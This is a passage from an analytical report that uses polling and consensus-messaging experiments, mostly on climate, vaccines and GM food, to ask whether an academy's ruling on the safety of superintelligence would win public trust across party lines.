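| Scientists have too much influence in policy debates | 20 | 34 | 7 |
| Public opinion should play an important role in guiding policy on scientific issues | 48 | 55 | 40 |

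Republicans are less hostile to scientists than the second row suggests. Although 64% would keep scientists out of policy debates, only 34% think scientists have too much influence now, and 16% think scientists make worse policy decisions than other people. Most Republicans seem to want scientists to supply facts and let others decide.

An academy ruling could satisfy that wish or go against it. A narrow report on which safety methods work would be the kind of fact-finding most Republicans say they want. But if Congress wrote the Statement's first condition into law, the committee's finding would help decide whether companies could build superintelligence, and opponents could fairly call that making policy. The last row of the table suggests that the Statement's other condition, public buy-in, might appeal more to Republicans than to Democrats. A campaigner who spoke only of scientific consensus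 would leave out the condition that Republicans may like better.

### Government, business and conservative distrust

Some scholars think that conservatives mainly object to government regulation, and distrust science because regulators rely on it. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, an essay by M. Anthony Mills and Price St. Clair in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes this view to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway and finds it too simple. If distrust of government were spreading to science, Republicans' trust in the two should move together. It doesn't, because their trust in government rises and falls with which party holds the White House. Republicans don't now favor science done for profit, either. According to Gallup, the share of Republicans with a positive view of the pharmaceutical industry fell from 45% in 2020 to 13% in 2023.

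A University of Amsterdam study supports Mills and St. Clair. The researchers asked 7,800 Americans about 35 scientific professions, according to The Independent's *Shocking extent to which American conservatives distrust science revealed in new survey*. PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* reports that conservatives trusted scientists less than liberals did, even in industrial chemistry and petroleum geology, which serve economic growth. The difference was largest in fields such as climatology and virology, so regulation or political controversy probably explains some of the distrust.

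### Being on people's side

In *Trust in scientists*, their report on the King's College survey, Duffy, Cohen and Morini (2026) conclude that trust depends less on whether people see scientists as expert than on whether they feel that scientists are "on the side of people like them". According to Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* (2026), 71% of Green supporters feel that scientists are on their side, compared with 60% of Labour, 50% of Conservative and 32% of Reform supporters.

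The finding fits the American results. Only 42% of Annenberg's respondents said that scientists "share my values", about half as many as called them competent. But part of the King's College result may come from the wording of the questions. "On my side" is close in meaning to "trustworthy", so the two answers were likely to go together. A single survey also can't show which came first, and people may decide that scientists are on their side because they already trust them. Pew's main question is also mostly about intentions, so the Republican decline since 2020 is largely a decline in belief that scientists mean well.

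Few critics of scientists in Britain distrust them strongly. Sense about Science's *TrustMapper*, an online tool based on the survey, sorts respondents into five groups. About a fifth are "Science Critics", but only 5% of all respondents rated their trust at three out of ten or lower, so roughly three-quarters of the critics must trust scientists at least moderately.

Trust also varies with who employs the scientists and what they study. In the same survey, 63% had high trust in scientists in general, compared with 54% for climate scientists, 42% for scientists in government and 34% for those in private companies. If a government commissioned a ruling on superintelligence and the academy relied on company data, the ruling would link the academy to the two least trusted of these groups. Among Green supporters, 84% had high trust in climate scientists, compared with 19% of Reform supporters.

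Some people's trust in scientists varies by topic, which suggests that they reject a conclusion first and find an objection afterwards. Sutton and Leach argue in *Why science is revered and rejected* that people do esteem science, but not absolutely, so they can still reject claims that clash with their values or interests. Wald and Bhatti had people read articles on salmonella, which is largely undisputed, and on heat waves, which are controversial because of climate change. A group they call moderates readily backed scientists' advice on salmonella but was much more skeptical of it on heat waves. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible belief that scientists face more political pressure on climate.

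Mills and St. Clair suggest that some groups feel scientists are not on their side because they often don't know any. They draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that people come to trust distant systems of expertise by meeting a representative, such as a family doctor. College graduates have scientists among their friends and neighbors, but Americans who didn't go to college or who belong to an evangelical church often don't. Evangelical Protestants make up 14% of the population and 2% of scientists. This explanation is plausible, and it would account for why less educated and more religious people have trusted scientists less for fifty years. It can't account for the sudden fall in trust between April 2020 and December 2021, because people's friends and neighbors didn't change much in that time.

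### What COVID-19 added

The pandemic clearly contributed to the fall. Confidence in scientists dropped while it lasted, almost entirely among Republicans, and opinions of public health officials changed even more. Mills and St. Clair cite Pew figures showing that 84% of Republicans approved of these officials at the start, ten points more than among Democrats. Later, only 35% of Republicans said the officials had done a good or excellent job, against 79% of Democrats. The share of Republicans who thought scientists focus on real-world problems fell from 69% in 2019 to 52% in 2024. Between May 2020 and September 2022, support for scientists taking an active role in policy debates fell in both parties, from 43% to 29% among Republicans and from 75% to 66% among Democrats.

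The reasons for the fall are much less certain. Mills and St. Clair call the pandemic a breach of trust, citing the botched introduction of diagnostic tests and the changing advice on masks. But Democrats lived through the same mistakes, and about as many of them had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists afterwards as before, so mistakes alone can't be the cause. Republicans judged the same events more harshly, possibly because of party cues, local restrictions or a stronger dislike of being told what to do. Mills and St. Clair accept that false claims online also played a part, but doubt that they explain why people came to fight over science in particular.

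*Britain talks trust in science* (2026), by More in Common, a research group that studies social division, found that many people in Britain felt scientists had been overconfident in ways that later proved damaging. Others thought that politics had influenced the scientific advice, or that the authorities had dismissed personal freedom, children's wellbeing or people's livelihoods. These memories are several years old, and people's current politics may have shaped them.

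Prior distrust mattered too. The Conversation's article says that during the pandemic a third of people in the UK came to trust science more and 7% came to trust it less, and that distrust before the pandemic strongly predicted distrust during it. Prior distrust can't be the main reason in the United States, where most Republicans had confidence in scientists when the pandemic began. Many of them, though, had only "a fair amount", which may have been easy to lose.

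Distrust of science may also have causes that have little to do with party. Wellcome's worldwide survey found that between 2020 and 2025 strong trust in science fell by 16 points among people struggling financially and by 10 points among those living comfortably, as Gale reports. Wellcome's chief executive, John-Arne Røttingen, suggested that poorer people count science among the institutions that fail them. He also thought that the politicization of vaccines and masks had probably contributed to the decline. Philippa Michael of Wellcome said that the survey identifies where trust has fallen but doesn't explain why, according to Eurasia Review's *Trust In Science Falls Fastest Among Those Left Behind* (2026).

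Some scientific organizations may have made matters worse by endorsing presidential candidates. Mills and St. Clair write that after the pandemic began it became common for prominent organizations to endorse Democrats for president, and they count giving up such endorsements among the easiest reforms. Republicans who already suspected scientists of taking sides could treat an endorsement as proof, though the polls can't separate its effect from that of other events in those years. Even if an academy endorses no one, voters who think of all scientific bodies as "the scientists" may hold other organizations' endorsements against it.

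## Do people trust the academies themselves?

Someone who trusts scientists may have no opinion of an academy, and pollsters rarely ask about academies. The best direct evidence comes from a single question. In February 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,650 American adults whose conclusion they would be more likely to accept if the National Academy of Sciences and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator, disagreed on the causes of climate change. Of those asked, 30% chose the Academy, 14% chose the EPA, 20% chose neither and 36% were not sure. The Academy's lead is well outside the 3.5-point margin of error, but most adults did not choose it.

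Annenberg's press release counts the National Academy of Sciences among the outside bodies that people trust more than federal health agencies, but the evidence is thinner for the Academy than for the medical bodies on the same list. The full results, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Government vs Non-Government Organizations Comparison Items* (2026), show that 82% of adults are confident that the American Heart Association gives the public trustworthy health information, compared with 77% for the American Academy of Pediatrics and 73% for the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for doctors. They include no such rating for the National Academy of Sciences, which respondents compared only with the EPA, and they don't break that comparison down by party.

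Colette Delawalla, who heads the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, welcomed the results but told Scientific American (*Americans trust federal scientists more than RFK, Jr., poll suggests*) that respondents were disproportionately wealthy, college-educated and politically independent. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, Annenberg's director, replied that her team weights the answers and has questioned the same people since 2021, which makes the team more confident about changes over time. Repeated questioning is a good reason to trust a trend, but Annenberg's published results show the Academy question in only one wave.

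### Why most people took neither side

Annenberg asked similar questions about medicine. The federal agency in those questions was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which issues national advice on vaccines and disease. Despite its name, the American Academy of Pediatrics is a professional association of children's doctors, not a science academy.

| Disagreement | Would accept the outside body (%) | Would accept the agency (%) | Neither (%) | Not sure (%) |
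|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Sciences v. EPA, on the causes of climate change | 30 | 14 | 20 | 36 |
| AMA v. CDC, on the safety of a vaccine | 34 | 15 | 17 | 34 |
| American Academy of Pediatrics v. CDC, on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns | 42 | 11 | 16 | 32 |

Some of the 36% who were not sure about the National Academy of Sciences must have heard of it, since almost as many were not sure about the AMA and the CDC, which are probably much better known.

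The same people also rated the AMA directly, and 73% were confident in it. Only 34% would accept its word over the CDC's, so at least 39% of adults had confidence in the AMA but did not side with it. At most 15% of adults sided with the CDC, so at least 24% trusted the AMA in general but, when the CDC contradicted it, either rejected both bodies or could not choose.

The National Academy of Sciences' 30% may be low for the same reason, so it probably understates how many people think well of the academy. But the lower kind of figure is more relevant to a ruling on superintelligence, because AI companies, and perhaps a federal agency, could put forward their own experts to dispute the ruling.

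Answers of "neither" vary by party much more than answers of "not sure". Annenberg had asked the AMA question in November 2025 in a separate online poll of 1,006 adults, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Omnibus SSRS* (2025) gives the results by party. Among Republicans, 32% would accept neither body, compared with 23% of independents and 8% of Democrats. The shares answering "not sure" were 25%, 28% and 30%, respectively. The poll counts people who lean toward a party as independents, so the Republican and Democratic figures cover only declared supporters.

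In all three groups, more people would accept the AMA's recommendation than the CDC's, by 31% to 13% among Republicans and 43% to 18% among Democrats. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC on vaccine* (2025), the center's Ken Winneg says that "most" people in each group would accept an AMA recommendation over a CDC one. That overstates the result, since the AMA had no majority in any group and as many Republicans rejected both bodies as accepted the AMA. Among adults under 30, 19% chose the AMA and 24% chose the CDC, while half of those aged 65 and over chose the AMA.

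The parties have long disagreed about climate change, so the people who rejected both the National Academy of Sciences and the EPA probably lean Republican as well. If so, an academy would have a hard time winning over this "neither" group, while either the academy or its opponents could persuade the larger, less partisan "not sure" group.

Respondents could also pick a side by guessing what each body would conclude. The National Academy of Sciences had already contradicted the Trump administration on climate change, as NewsNation's *National Academy of Sciences rebuffs Trump EPA’s effort to undo regulations fighting* reported, so a person worried about warming had reason to choose it without knowing anything about its methods. On hepatitis B, the pediatricians recommended a first dose for every newborn within 24 hours of birth, and the CDC had also advised vaccinating all newborns until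 December 2025. Some of the 42% who sided with the pediatricians may have preferred the advice they already knew, whereas there is no familiar advice on superintelligence.

### How many people know what an academy is?

Evidence on this is scarce and mostly indirect. *2012 Public Perceptions of Federal Agencies that Conduct Climate Change Research* (2012) reports a survey asking Americans how much scientific research 11 federal agencies carried out. The list included NASA, the CDC and the National Science Foundation, but not the National Academy of Sciences. Between a quarter and a half of participants said they didn't know. The survey is fourteen years old, and people can have heard of an agency without knowing how much research it does. Still, if that many people did not know how much research large government agencies do, most probably could not describe the work of the academy, which mainly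 writes reports for officials.

Individual scientists are not well known either. Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, has asked Americans for more than a decade whether they can name a living scientist, and it takes the answers as a sign of scientists' low visibility. *Can you name a living scientist?* (2026) reports that mentions of Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist and television presenter, rose by 13 points in a year, while 2% of answers named the Nobel laureate Roger Penrose. Television seems to make scientists better known than honors such as election to an academy do.

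Someone who had never heard of the National Academy of Sciences could still answer Annenberg's question, because the name makes clear that its members are scientists. Some of the 30% may therefore reflect trust in scientists in general, which is far more common.

Being little known helps an academy, because voters are unlikely to resent an institution they have never heard of. But many people would first hear of the academy through its ruling on superintelligence, possibly from a politician who called the academy a club of professors or a government contractor.

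### Confidence in the federal agencies

A government agency could also judge whether superintelligence is safe, but Americans' confidence in existing scientific agencies has fallen quickly. In February 2024, Annenberg found that 76% of adults were confident that the CDC provided trustworthy public health information. This fell to 67% in February 2025, just after Donald Trump returned to office, and to 60% in February 2026. The share who were "very confident" fell from 31% to 13% over the two years. Confidence in the EPA on climate change and health fell from 73% in November 2023 to 53%.

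Trust has not recovered since. In August 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 61% of respondents were confident in the CDC and in the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and 59% in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. 87% were confident in their own doctors and nurses, almost the same as in 2024, so Americans have not lost faith in all medical advice.

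Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, told Scientific American that trust in public health began to decline before the current administration. He is right that it fell during the pandemic. According to *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024*, the share of adults with high confidence in the CDC fell from 82% in February 2020 to 56% in 2022. But on Annenberg's measure, confidence in the CDC held steady between 72% and 76% from June 2023 to September 2024, and fell again after that.

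Democrats account for most of the second fall. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) reported that 87% to 94% of Democrats, including those who lean Democratic, had confidence in the CDC, FDA and NIH from April 2021 to September 2024, but only 65% to 70% did by August 2025. Republicans' confidence in the CDC and FDA rose by about a quarter as much as Democrats' confidence fell.

Two polls from 2026 show larger changes. For AP-NORC (2026), the Associated Press and NORC worked with USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data, to survey 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health conducted the other poll, *One Year In* (2026), in March and April with the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity.

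| Measure | Period | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderate trust in information from federal agencies (AP-NORC) | 2024 to 2026 | 26 → 49 | 72 → 41 |
| Trust in the CDC's health recommendations (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health) | 2025 to 2026 | 63 → 67 | 92 → 34 |

In the AP-NORC poll, a 46-point Democratic lead in trust in federal information became an 8-point Republican lead within two years, as one would expect if people trusted the government's information when their own party was in power. But neither party now has a majority that trusts this information even moderately, so the two did not simply change places. Fortune's *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026), the Associated Press's story on the poll, reports that most adults have little or no trust in what the government says about elections and politics.

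The Harvard poll fits that explanation less well, because Republicans' trust in the CDC rose by only 4 points. This may be partly because the first survey took place in March 2025, when Trump was already in office, and so missed any rise that came with his return. But Annenberg's comparison, which starts in September 2024, also shows only a small rise among Republicans. Republicans seem to have changed their minds more about government information in general than about the health agencies.

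Two months into the new administration, 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC's recommendations, but their trust collapsed in the following year. They may therefore object to what the new leaders did, not just to who appointed them. In the Harvard poll, 68% of all adults said that the leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on the agencies' recommendations, which is consistent with this explanation. Annenberg's figures suggest the decline began earlier, so the timing remains uncertain.

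### Would an academy escape the reversal?

If the same thing happened to an academy, whether a voter believed its ruling would depend on who was president. There are some reasons to think trust in an academy outside government would be steadier.

In November 2025, Republicans preferred the AMA to the CDC by more than two to one even though a Republican administration ran the CDC, so loyalty to the party in power can't explain their preference. In February 2026, 67% of adults were confident in career scientists at the federal health agencies, but only 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders. Academy members elect one another, so at least the voters who know how the academy works should see them as more like career scientists than agency leaders. Between October 2024 and October 2025, each party's confidence in scientists in general barely moved, while its confidence in federal agencies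 changed sharply.

An academy whose reputation stayed the same whoever was president might still have a partisan gap in trust as wide as the one for scientists in general.

Being outside government also did little to protect trust during the pandemic. Between February 2020 and June 2022, confidence in professional medical organizations fell by 26%, compared with 25% for the NIH. Annenberg's account of the AMA's lead in 2025 suggests why. For decades the AMA and the CDC relied on the same research and gave the same advice, so people who were angry about that advice had no reason to trust one more than the other. Public trust in the two diverged only after the CDC changed its position on vaccines.

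All of Annenberg's questions are about an outside body that disagrees with the government. An academy might be believed much less if it agreed with an administration that half the country distrusted. Suppose a Republican president wanted American companies to build superintelligence and the National Academies then ruled it safe. Many Democrats, who now make up most of the Academies' likely supporters, might suspect that the White House had pressured the committee. A ruling that it was unsafe would look more independent to them, but Republicans might see it as opposition to their party. No poll has tested either case, so this is only a guess from the pattern of the answers.

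Being outside the federal government seems to help agencies keep public trust to some extent. In the Harvard poll, trust in state health agencies fell from 80% to 66%, and trust in local ones fell from 82% to 70%. Those drops are roughly half the CDC's fall of 27 points. These agencies are still part of government, but the president doesn't appoint their leaders.

The National Academies' independence from government is open to dispute. They are a private nonprofit, but their usual sponsors are federal agencies. On 14 November 2025, according to the National Academies, the EPA told the National Academy of Sciences to terminate all work on one of its activities, and the advance version of the report became the final product. A sponsor can evidently cut an academy's work short even if it cannot change the conclusions, and a voter who heard about this might doubt the academy's independence.

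An academy could also lose trust because of political endorsements that other scientific bodies make. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* describes an experiment on the effect of the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal less than those who did not, and they rated American scientists in general as less well informed and less impartial. The effect on scientists was much smaller than the effect on the journal, but it was statistically significant, and Biden supporters showed no significant gain to offset it.

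## Does hearing an expert consensus change people's minds?

A voter who trusts an academy may read its ruling and still keep her opinion. In experiments, most of them about climate change, people who read a message describing an expert consensus usually change their idea of what scientists think a good deal, their own beliefs a little, and their views on policy hardly at all.

### Two theories of expert agreement

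The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues proposed the gateway belief model. Few people can judge the evidence on a complex subject for themselves, so, as Rode et al. (2021) explain the model, they treat agreement among scientists as a sign of how strong the evidence is. In the model, someone who learns that nearly all climate scientists agree becomes surer that climate change is real, then worries more about it, and then becomes more willing to support policies against it. The belief about scientists is the "gateway" because changing it changes the others.

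The rival theory comes from *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), by Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and his colleagues Jenkins-Smith and Braman. They asked why the public disagrees so sharply about facts on which expert scientists largely agree. They argue that people form beliefs about risk that suit their values, and judge experts the same way. People notice and remember the experts whose conclusions their group likes, and think less of the others. As a result, people with opposite opinions each end up believing that most real experts are on their side.

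Under the gateway model, an academy's ruling that superintelligence is unsafe would move people in every political group toward the academy's view, as long as they heard about it. If Kahan and colleagues are right instead, people whose values fit the ruling would accept it, while the rest would decide that the committee members were not proper experts, and the two groups might end up further apart.

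### Who counts as an expert

Kahan and colleagues tested their theory on about 1,500 American adults, whom they sorted by values. "Hierarchical individualists" respect traditional authority and dislike interference with business and private choices. "Egalitarian communitarians" worry about inequality and favor collective solutions. The first group overlaps with conservatives and the second with liberals, though not perfectly.

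Participants imagined that a friend was thinking of reading a book to help him make up his mind on a disputed question. They saw the author's photograph and credentials and read an extract. The three fictional authors each had a doctorate from one leading university, a professorship at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. One wrote about global warming, one about burying nuclear waste, and one about letting people carry concealed handguns. Some participants read an extract in which the author called the risk high, and others read one in which the same author called it low. They then said whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

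When the climate author warned that the risk was high, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he said that the evidence was too weak to justify alarm, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him. Whether people accepted the other two authors as experts also depended on the authors' conclusions.

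Many participants clearly didn't rate the author on his academy membership alone. This is the most discouraging evidence for anyone who hopes an academy's prestige would make people believe its ruling, but the experiment was quite different from a real ruling. Participants judged one man's book rather than a committee's conclusion, and they rated the author without saying whether he had changed their minds.

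The ratings don't prove bias either, because an honest person may also think less of an expert who reaches a surprising conclusion. Suppose a voter sees a 10% chance that developers can build superintelligence safely, and an even chance that the academy is careful. A careful academy would say "safe" nine times in ten when that was true and one time in ten when it was false. Otherwise she thinks the academy is a rubber stamp, which would say "safe" nine times in ten whatever the facts were. The academy then rules "safe". A careful academy had an 18% chance of doing so by her reckoning (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), and a rubber stamp had a 90% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability she should now give to the academy's being careful is

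0.5 × 0.18 / (0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.17.

After the ruling, the pessimist's estimate that superintelligence can be safe rises only from 10% to 17%. An optimist who began with the same doubts about the academy but thought safety 90% likely is now 94% sure of safety and gives the academy a 48% chance of being careful. The two agreed about the academy beforehand, but their estimates that it is careful now differ by 31 points, although neither was defending a side.

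But both of them moved toward the ruling. Someone who reasons this way moves away from a verdict only if she thinks the academy is more likely to give it when it is false than when it is true. Kahan's ratings therefore can't distinguish honest doubt from motivated reasoning. Experiments that measure people's beliefs can help, because they show whether skeptics move toward a message or away from it.

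### What a one-sentence message does

The largest such experiment is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024). In July and August 2023, an international team recruited people through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts, and analyzed answers from 10,527 adults on six continents.

Each participant first guessed what percentage of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The average guess was 85%, and 72% of participants guessed below the true figure, which the researchers put at 97%. A computer then assigned participants randomly to three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree. Another read the same sentence and also that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The control group read an equally high but unrelated figure, that 97% of dentists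 recommend brushing your teeth twice a day. After reading a short text about the film *Dune 2* as a distraction, everyone guessed the percentage again and answered questions about their own views.

The table compares people who read the plain 97% message with the control group. Researchers measure such effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The last column uses the effects to estimate the share of readers who would score above the middle person in the control group, assuming answers follow a bell curve. That share would be 50% if the message had no effect.

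| Question | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Readers above the middle of the control group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of climate scientists who agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 68 |
| Is climate change happening? | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 52 |
| Do humans cause it? | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 54 |
| Is it a crisis? | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 | 52 |
| How worried are you? | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 52 |
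| Should society do more about it? | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 51 |

The effect in the first row is a rise of roughly 8 points on the 100-point scale, estimated from how widely people's first guesses varied. The message closed about two-thirds of the average 12-point gap between people's guesses and the true figure. If people's own beliefs varied as much as their guesses on a 100-point scale, belief in human causation rose by less than 2 points and support for action by about a third of a point.

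An average shift of 2 points could mean that everyone moved by 2 points, which nobody would notice in conversation, or that one person in fifty went from complete disbelief to complete certainty. The table's last column is probably a better guide to the political effect. In a country evenly divided over whether humans cause climate change, the message would persuade about 4 more people in 100 that they do. That could decide a close referendum, and the message is easy to repeat. Support for action would rise by only about 1 person in 100, or 3 at the top of the 95% interval.

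The policy question was also an easy one, since it asked whether society should do more or less about climate change without naming a tax, a law or a price. The public buy-in that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires is closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

Adding the 88% figure did not change people's worry, their belief in a crisis or their support for action. One reason may be that participants had already guessed 84% on average, so there was little misperception to correct. The researchers also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to persuade, because earlier studies found that even small signs of dissent among scientists weaken a consensus message. An academy therefore has to choose between candor and persuasion, since publishing a single dissent from a ruling on superintelligence could undo much of the effect of the other committee members' agreement.

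### Did the message divide people?

The 27-country test gave little evidence that a consensus message makes skeptics more skeptical. People on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists raised their estimates of scientific agreement at least as much as others did, so the researchers call consensus messages "non-polarizing."

Skeptics raised their guesses more, mainly because they started lower and had more room to rise. But among people with the same first guess, such as 75%, someone on the left would probably raise it slightly more than someone on the right. Either motivated reasoning or honest doubt could explain this difference.

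A more serious limitation is that these comparisons by politics and trust concern what people think scientists believe. A person can learn that 97% of climate scientists agree and still think they are wrong. Kahan argues in *They've already gotten the memo!*, a post on his research project's blog, that Republicans and Democrats already know what climate scientists believe, so ignorance of the consensus can't be what divides them. The 27-country results fit his argument in part. Most American participants underestimated the agreement, but their average first guess was already 88.5%. The American sample was small and unusually well educated, so the rest of the country may know less.

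Results on American conservatives vary. In some experiments the message moved conservatives less than liberals, in others it moved them equally or more, and in a few it moved them in the wrong direction. The 27-country team cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, on climate messages. Together they put the effect at 0.56 standard deviations on perceived agreement among scientists, and at between 0.09 and 0.12 on people's own beliefs and worry. The more recent one found that political ideology made no difference to the effect. The other covered many kinds of climate message, not only those about consensus, and found no effect on support for public action.

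These averages are close to the 27-country results, even though the new samples came largely from social media and many of the older ones were nationally representative. Most of the earlier experiments were in the United States, with a few in Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Germany. The agreement across different samples is the best reason to trust the general size of the effects.

### Why the effect fades between belief and policy

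The near-zero effect on policy does not refute the gateway belief model, which predicts that influence passes from one belief to the next. Suppose that a one-unit rise in perceived agreement raises a person's own belief by 0.2 units, and that a one-unit rise in belief raises support for action by 0.3 units. These two figures are invented. The message's effect of 0.47 on perceived agreement would then produce

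0.47 × 0.2 = 0.09 on belief, and 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.03 on support for action.

Both numbers are close to what the researchers found. Most of the effect disappears at each step, so the model can be correct even if the effect on policy is too small to matter.

It is harder to establish that the steps cause one another. Experimenters randomly assign who reads the message, so they can attribute a difference in perceived agreement to it, but they don't randomly assign who believes that scientists agree. Someone may believe that scientists agree because she already worries about the climate, which reverses the order the gateway model proposes. Rode et al. note that experiments test the model directly if they question the same people before and after the message, and indirectly if they only compare readers with non-readers. The 27-country team asked about scientific agreement both times but about personal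 beliefs only afterward, and they acknowledge that their data can't test the causal chain.

### A message from the National Academies

A ruling on superintelligence would look more like a summary of a committee's findings than like "97% of scientists agree." Asheley Landrum, William Hallman and Kathleen Hall Jamieson tested such a summary on whether genetically modified food is safe to eat, a question on which American opinion doesn't follow party lines.

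In 2016 a National Academies committee reviewed the research on genetically engineered crops and found no substantiated evidence that those then on sale posed different risks to human health from ordinary crops. More than 100 Nobel laureates also signed a letter defending the technology. But over 300 members of a European network of scientists had signed a statement that there was no consensus on safety. The scholar Sheldon Krimsky and the journalist Tim Schwab later argued that the committee had undisclosed conflicts of interest, because six of its 20 members had received money from biotechnology companies and five held relevant patents.

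Landrum and her colleagues shortened all four texts and recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant read one of the texts or, in the control group, a short history of baseball. Before the reading, the researchers asked how often people bought food labeled as free of genetically modified ingredients, and hid that question among others about shopping to avoid raising the subject too early.

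Of the people who read the National Academies' message, 95% understood it to mean that the food was safe. On a six-point scale of how well each message represented the scientific community, readers rated those from the Academies and the laureates about half a point higher than the two critical ones. But none of the messages changed people's concern about genetically modified food or their estimate of the share of scientists who think it safe, which was about 60% in the control group. The best predictor of people's concern was how often they had been buying food with the label.

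The experiment found no effect on concern, but this is weak evidence that the texts had none, because only about 100 people read each one. In groups that small, differences of 0.14 standard deviations often arise by chance, and the experiment could not have detected an effect as small as those on climate beliefs. Its failure to find an effect on perceived agreement is stronger evidence, since it would probably have detected one as large as the effect in the 27-country test.

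The most likely explanation is that the National Academies' message had no percentage in it. Participants in the climate experiments read "97%" and had to name a percentage minutes later, so some may have just remembered the number. The rise in their estimates may also be weaker evidence than it seems that people accept a consensus, because a person who goes from 75% to 97% probably already thought that scientists broadly agreed. Academy reports seldom give such a figure, and a report on superintelligence could hardly do so unless someone had polled the relevant scientists.

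People who avoided genetically modified food found the argument in the National Academies' message weaker than other readers did, and they doubted that it represented the views of scientists in general. Kahan and colleagues would have predicted this. People's opinion of a technology can apparently affect their view of the experts even when the subject is not partisan.

### When someone calls the science political

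Nobody in that experiment read both the National Academies' conclusion and the attack on its committee, but a voter who followed a ruling on superintelligence would probably read both kinds of message. Bolsen and Druckman (2015) studied how people respond to that combination. They define politicizing science as stressing its inherent uncertainty, and the possibility of other explanations, to cast doubt on a consensus, usually to advance an agenda and not for the sake of accuracy. People can use this tactic against any finding, because scientists can never prove one beyond all doubt and are trained to point out what they don't know.

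Their experiments used nationally representative American samples and new energy technologies on which most people had no firm opinion. Participants read about a scientific consensus, and some also read a claim that politics had made the science uncertain or unreliable. The claim weakened the effect of the consensus information. The researchers warned some participants beforehand to disregard such claims and gave others a correction afterward. Both helped, and warnings helped more, according to slides from a Society for Risk Analysis webinar on this work (SRA, 2018). Corrections worked better when people wanted an accurate answer rather than one that suited them.

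Bolsen and Druckman repeated the experiment on climate change in 2018. Other researchers now cite that study as one in which a consensus message failed to move American conservatives or moved them in the opposite direction. The result may differ from those of the energy experiments because people who had heard little about a new technology had no party position to defend, whereas most Americans had known their party's position on climate change for years.

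Superintelligence is still closer to the new energy technologies. It would also be true to say that its science is uncertain, which makes the definition hard to apply. A company lobbyist and a worried researcher could say in the same words that the committee had overstated its evidence, and differ only in their motives. An academy that warned people to ignore all such criticism would be asking them to ignore honest critics too.

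### How long the effect lasts

Studies cited by the 27-country researchers found that people still remember something of a consensus message days and weeks later. These results concern people's estimates of scientific agreement, which the message changes most, not their worry or support for policy. A bill on superintelligence could take a year or more to pass Congress, so the effect of a single announcement would probably fade before the vote.

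Repeating a consensus message helps, but less each time, because people who have already corrected their estimate have less left to correct. Encouragingly for an academy, a second message still worked for people who said they had come across a mixture of contradictory claims since the first. The researchers took this to suggest that repeating messages is worthwhile on disputed issues, where opponents also repeat theirs.

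### Why survey experiments overstate what a report achieves

Participants in a survey experiment are shown the message, but few voters opened the National Academies' 420-page report on genetically engineered crops. If one adult in five hears of an academy's ruling, and it has the largest effect on personal belief in the table, it would bring 4 in 100 of those who hear it over to the majority view. That is less than 1 in 100 of all adults. The one-in-five figure is a guess and may well be too high.

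Survey methods increase the effect in other ways too. The 27-country researchers asked people to guess the percentage before showing them the real one, since earlier work had found that the contrast makes a message more effective. They also measured the results within minutes. Some people quit as soon as they had read their statement. Among those who had just read about climate scientists, the quitters had guessed about 78% or 79%, while people who finished had guessed about 84%, so the researchers lost some of the people the message was meant for. Quitting was no more common after the climate messages than after the one about dentists, so it probably had more to do with boredom than with anger, and bored readers can leave much sooner outside an experiment.

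Experiments also remove the messenger's politics. Participants in the 27-country experiment believed that a computer had picked the sentence at random from a database of media statements. In real life, people usually hear that scientists agree during an argument, from someone with an agenda. Kahan therefore thinks that experiments on consensus messages don't carry over to the outside world, and he expects real campaigns to reinforce polarization. A voter who keeps hearing "the scientists agree" from the other party comes to associate scientists with that party.

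These experiments may underestimate the effects. The 27-country sample was young, urban and educated, and 68% had a university degree, so many participants already accepted most of the message. People who were less familiar with the message changed their estimates more. Very few people today could say what scientists think about the safety of superintelligence, so a first announcement could change their picture of expert opinion far more than another announcement about climate change could.

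The effect of a real report is harder to isolate because there is no control group that hasn't heard the news. After the National Academies published their 2016 report on genetically engineered crops, the tone on Twitter became less negative and the public became more ambivalent about the risks, according to the paper *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine report on genetically engineered crops*.

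## Is "safe" harder to believe than "unsafe"?

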